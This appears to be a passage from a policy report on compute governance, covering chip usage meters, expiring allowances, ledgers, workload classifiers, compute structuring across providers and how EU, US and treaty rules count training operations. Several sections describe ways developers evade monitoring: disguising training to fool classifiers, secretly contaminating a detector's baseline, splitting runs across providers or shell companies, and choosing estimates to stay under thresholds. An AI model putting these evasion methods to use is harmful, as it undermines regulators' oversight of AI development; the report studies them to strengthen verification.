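Owners might also respond to an expiry date by running chips on work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose the example cluster has five days left and more allowance than it needs. At 700 watts per chip, running all 10,000 chips for five days would use 840 megawatt-hours, which would cost $67,000 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner might run experiments worth slightly more than the electricity, which wouldn't be waste from the owner's point of view, but would gain nothing by running meaningless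 calculations.

Owners have a much stronger incentive to run meaningless work if the regulator bases next month's allowance on this month's use. An owner who expected to need the full allowance later would have a reason to keep its chips running now. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by basing allowances on the chip inventory and the owner's plans instead of past use.

Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, argue that long licences encourage owners to invest but make it harder for a resource to reach someone who values it more, while short licences do the reverse. As a compromise, they propose a licence that depreciates over time. Their work isn't about chips, but a regulator could apply the idea by letting unspent allowance shrink gradually.

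For example, unspent allowance could lose half its value every month. An owner who received a month's allowance at the start of each month and used none of it would have 1.97 months' worth after the sixth allowance, compared with six months' worth under full carry-over. The balance would never reach two months' worth, however long they waited. An owner whose chips were under repair for one month would keep half of that month's allowance instead of losing it all. The chip would still need a trustworthy date to apply the reduction.

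A simpler alternative is for the regulator to let allowances expire and replace them when the owner documents a good reason for not using them, such as a repair or a late grid connection. The owner could then make up the lost work without keeping a reserve of allowances on the chip, and the regulator could stop granting replacements in an emergency. Owners would have to trust the regulator to handle ordinary requests quickly, because a month's delay in replacing an allowance would leave a repaired chip idle for another month.

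## Chips that change job, customer or owner

A chip's lifetime total shows how much work it has done, but not who ordered the work or which models it went into. One chip may train a model in spring and serve another company's users in autumn, and its meter adds both to the same total. A regulator who wants to limit a company or a model has to split that total between the companies or models involved.

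### Four ledgers

The regulator could keep a ledger, or running record of use, for each chip, each customer who rents chips, each owner or each model. Suppose a cloud company owns one of the chips in the running example and rents it to a developer, Alder. Alder trains a model on the chip, then uses the chip to generate text for users, then sublets it to another developer, Birch. The cloud company later sells the chip to a third developer, Cedar.

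| Days | Activity | Operations (× 10^21) | Customer on the invoice | Owner | Training total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Alder trains at 40% utilization | 4.1 | Alder | Cloud company | Alder's model |
| 90 | Alder serves users at 5% | 0.4 | Alder | Cloud company | None |
| 60 | Birch trains at 40% | 2.1 | Alder | Cloud company | Birch's model |
| 5 | The chip is in transit | 0 | None | Cedar | None |
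| 90 | Cedar trains at 40% | 3.1 | None | Cedar | Cedar's model |

The chip's ledger ends the year at 9.7 × 10^21 operations. The cloud company's customer ledger shows 6.6 × 10^21 for Alder and nothing for Birch, because Alder paid for all 270 days. If Alder also keeps a ledger for its tenants, Birch's work is counted in both Alder's ledger and the cloud company's. A regulator who added those two ledgers would get 8.7 × 10^21 operations, although the chip had performed 6.6 × 10^21 by the end of the 270 days.

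Other work is missing from some records. Cedar pays no rent, so its 3.1 × 10^21 operations don't appear in any customer ledger. Training totals leave out Alder's 90 days of serving users, although those days made up a quarter of the year.

The owner ledger counts all the work exactly once, but it attributes Alder's and Birch's work to the cloud company. A rule that limits how much an owner can compute in a period therefore has to specify whether rented work counts toward the chip owner's limit or the customer's.

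Dated meter readings would solve much of this. If the meter showed 6.6 × 10^21 operations at the sale and 9.7 × 10^21 at the end of the year, Cedar performed 3.1 × 10^21. The same subtraction separates Birch's work from Alder's, provided Alder reports when the sublet began and ended. It can't separate Alder's training from its text generation unless someone also records when the chip changed jobs, and it doesn't work at all if two jobs share the chip. The model ledger therefore requires evidence beyond meter readings.

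### Assigning work to a model

The software that schedules jobs in a data centre logs which chips each job used and for how long. Adding up the operations from every job that contributed to a model gives the model's total. But the log doesn't prove what a job was for, and compute providers normally can't inspect their customers' code to find out.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers combine several kinds of evidence. A provider would first list its hardware configurations that are large enough to train the most advanced models, which rules out most customers. It would ask the remaining customers to declare their intended use, then compare their declarations with technical signals such as chip activity and network traffic. If the signals were unclear or didn't match the declaration, the provider would investigate.

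*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check a whole site without identifying every job. The site's operator keeps a register of what the chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by repeating parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

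The example cluster of 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors confirmed that 60 million were used for permitted work, 27.6 million would remain unexplained. In that time, the chips could perform at most 9.9 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, just short of 10^26. They could perform twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the inspectors would need to confirm about 74 million chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^26. The inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours at different sites, because a developer could spread one run across several.

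### How well signals identify the work

Workload classification identifies a chip's work from its technical signals. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data in detail. All 3,430 labelled jobs trained neural networks, so a classifier built on them can learn to tell an image-recognition network from a language model, but not training from text generation.

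One of the methods that Tang and colleagues tested was 93% accurate on a minute of data from the middle of each job but only 82% accurate on the first minute. They suggest that different jobs may look alike at the start because the chips are still loading and preparing data.

Heim and colleagues warn against expecting 95% accuracy in practice. The researchers mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers' work varies more. A 5% error rate may also be too high when an error could lead a provider to report an innocent customer. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training very large models. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those customers, but also about 50 of the other 990.

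The two 2026 classifiers described earlier detect whether a chip is training, which is the more relevant question, and their developers also tried to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing their classifier on a family it had not seen. It detected 92% of the disguised training on average, but less than half for the hardest family.

But disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69% in tests by Gargiulo and Kulp. With the same losses, a run that normally takes 289 days on the example cluster would take between 402 and 941 days.

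A newer method checks the operator's declaration directly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle or generating text, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector raises an alarm at anything that doesn't resemble the declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with its own detector, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

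The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector can learn to classify training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one form of disguised training. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning that it had failed. The test used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

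A single meter for a whole data centre would need far less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated one and looked for the regular rhythm of power use that training produces. Over a day of observation, the most effective way of disguising training escaped detection in 13% of simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Observing for longer might help, but a disguise that escapes detection one day could escape it the next day for the same reason.

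These newer methods can expose a false claim that chips were not training, but they don't show which model the chips were training. If Alder had trained two models in its 120 days, the signals might look much the same for both. The regulator would still need job records or declarations to divide the 4.1 × 10^21 operations between the two models.

### One training run at two providers

Suppose a compute threshold applies at 10^26 operations, and a developer needs that many to train a model. If the developer splits the work evenly between two compute providers, each correctly records 5 × 10^25 operations, and neither sees a customer reach the threshold. Splitting work to avoid a threshold is called compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report.

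*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) distinguishes two ways to split a training run between two providers. In a sequential split, the developer trains the model at one provider, then copies the partly trained model to the other and continues there. In a parallel split, both providers' chips work at the same time and exchange updates. A sequential split is easier because the training itself hardly changes.

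Heim and colleagues argue that providers should estimate each customer's rate of operations as well as the total. The rate can show that a customer is working at the scale of a reportable run long before the total does.

For example, 20,000 of the example chips at 40% utilization perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 5 × 10^25 operations in 72 days, when the developer would move to the other provider. But 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second is enough to reach 10^26 in 180 days, so a regulator could ask providers to flag any customer above that rate. The first provider could then flag the developer after one day, with the total still below 1% of the threshold.

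The developer would avoid this flag by using the providers in parallel. With 10,000 chips at each provider, it would finish in 145 days, but each provider would see only 4 × 10^18 operations per second.

The regulator could lower the flag to about 2.1 × 10^18 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations needs that average rate to finish in 18 months, which Seferis and Fist assume is about the longest training time a developer would accept. The lower flag would catch both halves of the parallel run. But the developer could then rent 5,000 chips from each of four providers, which would keep the rate at each just below the flag. Each further reduction in the flag would catch more ordinary customers.

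Parallel splits are easier to detect if someone adds up the providers' figures. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommends that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names two lists share without revealing the rest. If sharing began at 50% of the threshold, it would just catch a run split equally between two providers, but not one split among three.

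Seferis and Fist would instead have providers report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names. That body could add up smaller shares if the jobs were large enough to report. Either scheme also requires providers to know who their customers are, because a developer that rents through two shell companies looks like two customers. Heim and Egan would therefore require customers to disclose their ultimate owners.

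Without shared records, a provider has less information. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a customer's chips exchange with outside addresses, since the parts of a parallel run have to exchange updates. But these exchanges can be infrequent. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Heim and colleagues argue that if a regulator sets the threshold slightly above current models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of a run below the threshold. Few companies can supply computing on that scale. The argument works well when the run is 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26, but a developer would need only two providers to split a run that just reaches the threshold.

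A regulator could also apply a rate limit to the hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a regime in which developers must report large training runs and owners must report clusters above a certain performance. It examines a developer who avoids reporting by linking many small clusters, each equivalent to at most 16 H100s, over ordinary internet connections. Sixteen of the example chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilization, so the developer would need about 1,000 such clusters to reach 10^26 operations in 180 days, even if the connections did not slow training.

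### Lawful customers above the flag

A rate flag can also catch large customers who are doing nothing wrong. How often this happens depends on how the provider estimates the rate. A company generating text at 5% utilization would need almost 130,000 of the example chips to reach 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second. But a provider that assumed 40% utilization instead of measuring it would flag the company at about 16,000 chips. Measuring utilization would remove most of these false flags.

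Short projects are harder to exclude. A scientific simulation that ran at 8 × 10^18 operations per second for ten days would perform 6.9 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. The regulator could ignore customers who stayed above the flagged rate for less than 30 days, but a developer could then train for 29 days at each of five providers and reach 10^26 operations unnoticed.

It is safer to flag customers early and then find out what they are doing. Heim and Egan list several differences between large training runs and services for users that a provider can observe without seeing a customer's code. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips and exchanges little data with external networks. A service for users can run on smaller groups of chips in different places, sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and may be less busy at night.

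Some flagged customers will be training large models lawfully. Flagging them is still correct, because the regulator needs to know whether their runs will cross the threshold. Their number should also be manageable. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million, though they expected more developers to reach that scale as training runs grew. The objection is therefore much stronger if the regulator cuts off customers who reach a certain rate than if it asks them to explain their work.

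### Registers of chip owners

A provider's customer ledger no longer covers chips once the provider sells them. Heim and Egan point out that American export controls apply to the first sale of a chip but give the government no oversight of later transfers. A register of owners could track those transfers.

Under one proposal, an international non-profit organisation would run a register of chips. The manufacturer would enter each new chip under an identifier that is hard to remove or forge. When the chip changed hands, the buyer would have to confirm the transfer, so that a seller couldn't keep the chip and claim to have sold it. Cloud companies would enter rentals as temporary transfers, and owners would report chips they had lost or destroyed. The register could stop tracking chips sold in small numbers to low-risk buyers, such as video gamers, but a large AI company that later bought those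 chips would have to register them again.

Owners need a reason to keep the entries accurate. Under the same proposal, the manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would receive it in five yearly instalments, or $400 a year for a $40,000 chip. Random inspections would check the entries, and an owner with inaccurate records could lose part of the deposit. The sum is small compared with what a chip can earn, so it would probably do more to prevent careless record-keeping than deliberate concealment.

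A register of owners would be a convenient place to store meter readings, though it doesn't measure use itself. If nobody had read the meter when Cedar bought its chip, the regulator would know only that the chip had performed 9.7 × 10^21 operations by the end of the year. Cedar's share could be anything from zero to 7.8 × 10^21, the most the chip could do in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. With a reading from the day of the sale, the regulator could calculate that Cedar's share was 3.1 × 10^21.

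There is a precedent in aviation, where operators must replace some aircraft parts at the end of a fixed life. Section 43.10 of the US federal aviation regulations defines the "life status" of such a part as its accumulated hours, cycles (typically flights) or other measure that limits its life. Unless they have first made the part unusable, anyone who removes it and later sells it must pass on the tag, marking or other record of its life status, so the new owner can't treat it as unused.

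The aviation rule exists to track wear, so a part's total matters no matter who flew the aircraft. But a chip that has performed 10^22 operations is no more dangerous to its next owner than a new one. A chip's total at sale matters because it separates the seller's use from the buyer's, so the register would need to keep the date and both owners' names with the reading.

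## What current laws and proposals count, and who reports

Most AI laws that refer to computing power use the number of operations that went into a single model. The developer counts these operations and takes on new duties if the total passes a threshold. American export controls instead depend on how fast a chip can calculate, and a bill in Congress would require checks on where the chip is. None of these rules requires measuring how much computing an owner's chips do in a month or a year.

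The table compares four sets of existing rules with a revoked presidential order and two proposals. The proposals are the US Chip Security Act and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of AI more capable than humans.

| Rule | Status in 2026 | What it counts | Who reports | An unused chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
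| EU AI Act | In force | Operations used to train a model, threshold 10^25 | Developer | Adds nothing |
| California and New York laws | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | Operations used to train a model, threshold 10^26 | Developer | Adds nothing |
| US export controls | In force | A chip's peak rate, adjusted for number format | Exporter | Same rating as a busy chip |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 operations per model, and clusters that can perform 10^20 per second | Developer and cluster owner | Counts once it is part of a cluster |
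| Chip Security Act | Bill | Location | Chipmaker | Same treatment as a busy chip |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | 10^24 operations per training run, and clusters larger than 16 H100s | Owners and governments | Counts towards the 16 |

The training thresholds apply no matter how long the training takes. The chip ratings and cluster sizes don't cover a period of use, because they describe what hardware can do.

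### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act allows training runs of any size, but the developer of a model above this threshold has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but bears the burden of proof and has to comply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold for the same duties.

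The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". A model above it normally qualifies if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but raised the figure after a public consultation.

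A larger model doesn't always take more operations to train. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the lower threshold. Another has 0.6 billion parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer used eleven times as much training data.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that they didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models.

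The 10^25 threshold is less settled. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

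### What the developer has to include

A developer's first step in estimating a model's total is to decide which work belongs in it. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply that rule to several common cases:

| Work | Does the developer have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
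| Generating private training data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the final one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No |
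| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission counts the operations used to generate training data if the data is private, although Erben and colleagues, in a study it commissioned, advised leaving out the generation of reusable training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model-based formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 9.0 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. To get one trillion of those tokens, the developer had another model of the same size generate ten trillion and kept the best. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the ten trillion took 2 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold. If the developer counted only the operations used to generate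 the tokens it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, still under the threshold.

The developer could also get back under the threshold by making the generated data public. The Commission explains that such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The reason is practical, but as a result two identical models can have different totals.

### One model, two calculations

The next step is to estimate the operations. The Commission accepts a calculation from the hardware or from the model's design, and works through eight models, each by one method. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its total both ways. The model-based formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as before. The hardware calculation has three steps:

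1. Meta reported about 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time.
3. At 40% utilization, close to what Meta reported, they performed **4.4 × 10^25**.

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher than the model-based one. The reported hours may include interruptions, when chips were allocated but idle, and some work after the main training run. The choice of method has no legal effect in this case, because both estimates are about four times the threshold.

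The choice of method would matter for the smaller model. Suppose its developer trained it for 30 days on the cluster in the running example, with 10,000 chips at 40% utilization. The hardware estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 operations, while the estimate from the model's design is 9.0 × 10^24. Even before adding the generated data, the developer would have to notify the Commission under the hardware estimate but not under the design estimate.

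That data also makes the hardware estimate harder, because each kind of work needs its own measured utilization. If the cluster generated the ten trillion tokens at 5% utilization, it would need another 46 days, longer than the training itself. A developer who applied the 40% training utilization to those days would add 1.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^24.

### What a 30% margin allows

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the error is within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 9.0 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, developers compare the estimate itself with the threshold and don't have to add the margin first. The developer of a model that really took 1.25 × 10^25 operations could have an acceptable estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 and not have to notify.

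A developer who notifies the Commission reports the total to two significant figures. This is sensible given the error margin, but it would round the hardware estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25. Because the threshold applies only to models above 10^25, the rounded figure wouldn't show whether the model passed it.

Requiring notification whenever the top of the error range exceeds the threshold would reduce the problem. With a 30% margin, developers would have to notify for any estimate above 7.7 × 10^24. This would include some developers whose models were below 10^25, but nobody could avoid the duty just by choosing the more convenient method. The guidelines already require developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so a regulator could at least see afterwards how they reached a figure.

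### Estimates made before training ends

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. This gives the regulator time to prepare, which it would not have if developers waited for the final, more accurate total. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring the actual and expected total.

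Suppose a developer plans to run the example cluster for 30 days and expects 35% utilization, for a total of 9.1 × 10^24 operations. Once training begins, utilization turns out to be 45%, which puts the run on course to total 1.17 × 10^25 operations and pass the 10^25 threshold on day 26. If the developer notices the higher utilization on day three, the deadline for notifying the Commission is day 17, more than a week before the model reaches the threshold.

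Erben and colleagues looked for the earliest moment when a developer could reasonably be said to know a training run's total compute. Developers plan infrastructure three to 12 months before training, when estimates are still very uncertain. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training give better estimates. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit chips to the final run, which different parts of the study place anywhere from a few days to four weeks before the run starts. Developers would send more detail when training ended and again when the model was finished.

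This schedule assumes that training has a clear beginning and end. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, so that operations build up over years and the developer never commits to a single large training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that in this case the duty could begin when a developer adopts a plan that would take the model over the threshold within a set time.

### California and New York

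California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely. Both laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

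California's law counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. But it lacks the EU's detailed guidance on estimating the total and doesn't specify how much error is acceptable. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require them to report how many operations a model took, so each developer decides for itself whether its model is over the threshold.

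Different definitions can give the same model different totals. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^26. California's law doesn't mention generated data, so the developer could argue that its California total is only 9 × 10^25 and that the law doesn't apply. The EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, so it is less clear than California's law about models trained with integer arithmetic.

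The rules also differ for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the EU guidelines, a company normally takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25, and a company that used 10^24 to adapt the model would be far below it. California's definition also counts the original training run, so the adapted model's total would be 1.21 × 10^26. It is less clear whether the company that adapted the model would count as having trained it.

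A common definition would reduce this confusion and the cost of keeping several sets of accounts. Until there is one, developers could report separate figures for the main training run, later training and data generation instead of a single total. Each regulator could then add up the parts that its law includes.

### An order that counted operations and capacity

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report the location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

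About 100,000 of the example chips, using 16-bit numbers, would reach the cluster rule's threshold. That cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilization, or in less than 12 days at its theoretical peak. The government could therefore use the cluster rule to learn who was able to carry out a reportable training run within weeks, whether or not they had started one.

The order counted idle clusters the same as busy ones, but it did not count unconnected chips, because it defined a cluster as machines connected by a fast network in one data centre. It did not specify a number format for the peak rate. If the rate was calculated for 8-bit numbers, 50,000 of the example chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

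In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. Companies would have declared reportable training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The department hadn't finished the rule when the president revoked the order. The rule would not have produced a record of use, since a company could have reported a cluster without saying how many hours it ran.

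Erben and colleagues describe another provision, which required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and to report the training to the government. The EU and state laws give this reporting role only to developers.

### Export controls and the Chip Security Act

American export controls rate a chip by its "total processing performance". The exporter calculates this by multiplying the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, whether calculated from 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The main control applies to chips that score 4,800 or more, with a lower limit for chips that have high performance for their area.

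The rating describes the chip as it leaves the factory and doesn't change with use. This makes it convenient for customs officials, who have to decide before the chip has done any work, but the rating can't show whether the buyer later used the chip for a day or five years.

The Chip Security Act would add a check on chips' location after export, rather than their use. An amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion to restricted buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial supporting the bill.

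A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July it was due to become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Banks, but much about the defence bill was still uncertain.

A location check doesn't measure use, so a chip in an approved data centre would pass whether it was idle, serving users or training a prohibited model. Some checks may also fail when a chip is switched off, because it can't respond to a location request. The bill's main requirement would give the government no figure for operations or hours, though the Commerce Department would have to study additional security methods, which could in principle include usage meters.

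### Draft treaties

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and about a fortieth of the number used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be monitored. The agreement would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations.

The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it in a facility open to monitoring, even if the chips were idle. Running at their theoretical 8-bit peak for a year, 16 H100s would perform almost exactly 10^24 operations, which is the draft's training limit. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, they would need about five years. A single cluster below the hardware limit is therefore unlikely to exceed the training limit before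 inspectors have time to find it, but ten such clusters working together could do so in about 180 days if their connections didn't slow them down.

These limits would affect many more people than the EU's. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, 16 H100s cost $640,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. MIRI sets the limits so low because it wants to halt progress towards more capable AI, and because better training methods could make a given number of operations more dangerous over time. A regulator who only wanted to examine the most advanced models would have little reason to monitor a cluster of 17 chips.

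Under a treaty, other countries also have to trust the reports. A developer might have good reasons to be honest with its own government, but a rival country can't assume that the government will be honest in turn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent ways for countries to check large-scale AI work, without proposing a particular limit. Some rely on security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, while others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The aim is that a country would have to defeat several checks at once to hide a violation. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, so the methods that rely on people would probably be available sooner.

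### Checking a developer's figures

In the EU, the developer supplies the estimate, and a low figure can save it money. The simplest check is to compare the hardware-based and model-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something was wrong. But estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could halve one of its figures without raising suspicion, and a developer that falsified both consistently would pass the check.

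The EU AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how many operations each model's training used, how long it took and how much energy the model uses, and to provide these documents on request. EU regulators can therefore ask how long a training run took, although no legal duty depends on the length of the run.

The energy figure gives the regulator a third estimate. If the example cluster used 700 watts per chip for 30 days, the chips would consume about 5,000 megawatt-hours. A developer who reported that amount of energy but only 4.5 × 10^24 operations would be claiming a utilization of 17%, below the usual range for training. The regulator would first have to subtract the electricity used for cooling, but could then reasonably ask why utilization was so low.

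Cloud companies' records would be more independent. Erben and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators may lack the legal power to demand these records. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to supply the data as proof of compliance. This wouldn't work for a company that trains models in its own data centres, so regulators would depend more on its employees, whom EU law protects if they report violations.

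The regulator could also investigate whether a model's reported total is too low if the model scores far better on tests than others with similar totals. Better training methods would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone would not justify a fine.

### Trade secrets and the size of the report

A regulator can expose a company's secret by publishing only the total number of operations used to train a model. If the company has disclosed that the model has 100 billion parameters, and the published total is 9.0 × 10^24 operations, a competitor can divide the total by six times the number of parameters and learn that the company used about 15 trillion tokens. A competitor could learn more from detailed logs, including when training runs began, how often they failed and how efficiently the company used its chips.

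Erben and colleagues consider utilization less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its dataset, which makes hardware totals safer to report. They also argue against requiring a log for every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Taking one reading per chip per minute would produce 4.3 billion readings over a 30-day run on such a cluster. The regulator could instead ask for the average number of chips, their average utilization and the total running time.

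The averages need a precise definition because the method of averaging changes the total. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at 50% utilization for half the time and 50,000 chips at 30% for the other half. Multiplying the simple averages, 75,000 chips and 40%, understates the operations by about 8%. Weighting utilization by chip-hours gives an average of 43% and the correct total.

A regulator who receives only totals needs a way to check them. The developer could keep its daily logs and send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The regulator could then ask to see the logs for a few randomly chosen days and compare them with electricity or cloud records. If a developer had falsified 30 days of a 90-day run, a random sample of ten days would have a 99% chance of including at least one falsified day. The other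 80 days of logs would stay with the developer, and inspectors could read the sample at the company's premises so that no copy left the building.

The same approach would work for a rule on how much an owner computes in a period. The owner of the example cluster could report 10,000 chips, about 22 million chip-hours and an average utilization of 40% each quarter. The regulator could use those figures to calculate a total of 3.2 × 10^25 operations without learning what the chips were doing.

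### Small owners

A high threshold spares small companies most of this work. Erben and colleagues, citing figures from 2024, estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. If that continued, the same training run would cost about $1.6 million after five years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would gradually cover much smaller developers. California's revenue test exempts them from the law's heaviest duties, but it could also exempt a well-funded start-up that trained a very large model before it had many customers.

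Some small owners could report how many chips they have without reporting how much they use them. Sixty H100s running for a year at their theoretical 8-bit peak could perform at most 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A regulator concerned only with runs of at least 10^25 operations that finish within a year would therefore need only an annual chip count from their owner, not usage logs. If the owner's total rose above about 160 chips, it could start reporting chip-hours, and it would need to measure utilization only if those hours allowed for a run above the threshold.

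## Using both measures in one rule

An owner already uses time and operations together if they report chip-hours first and measure utilization only when those hours would allow a large training run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a similar order for cloud companies, in which an auditor uses rented hours to decide which customers' operations to add up. A regulator could also set a limit on each measure, or use one to check the other.

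In the table below, C is the number of operations that a chip or an owner has performed, Q is a limit on operations, t is today's date and T is an end date. W is the length of a period, H is a number of chip-hours, P is the peak rate per second and D is the number of operations that a developer declares.

| Combination | Logic | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at either limit | Stop when C ≥ Q or t ≥ T | Published in outline by O'Gara and colleagues |
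| Cap every rolling period | C(t) − C(t − W) ≤ Q on every date t | Illustration |
| Count operations only above a time ceiling | Count C if 3,600 × H × P > Q | Published by Avellar and Grunewald; the formula is an illustration |
| Check one measure against the other | Implied utilization = D ÷ (3,600 × H × P) | Published in a related form in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |

### Two limits on the same chips

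O'Gara and colleagues describe licences for a stated amount of work and a clock that would make licences expire. A chip with both would stop at whichever limit it reached first. Suppose each chip in the running example receives a licence for 10^21 operations that expires after 60 days. A chip training at 40% utilization would use up the operations in 29 days. A chip generating text at 5% utilization would need 231 days to use them, so it would stop when the licence expired.

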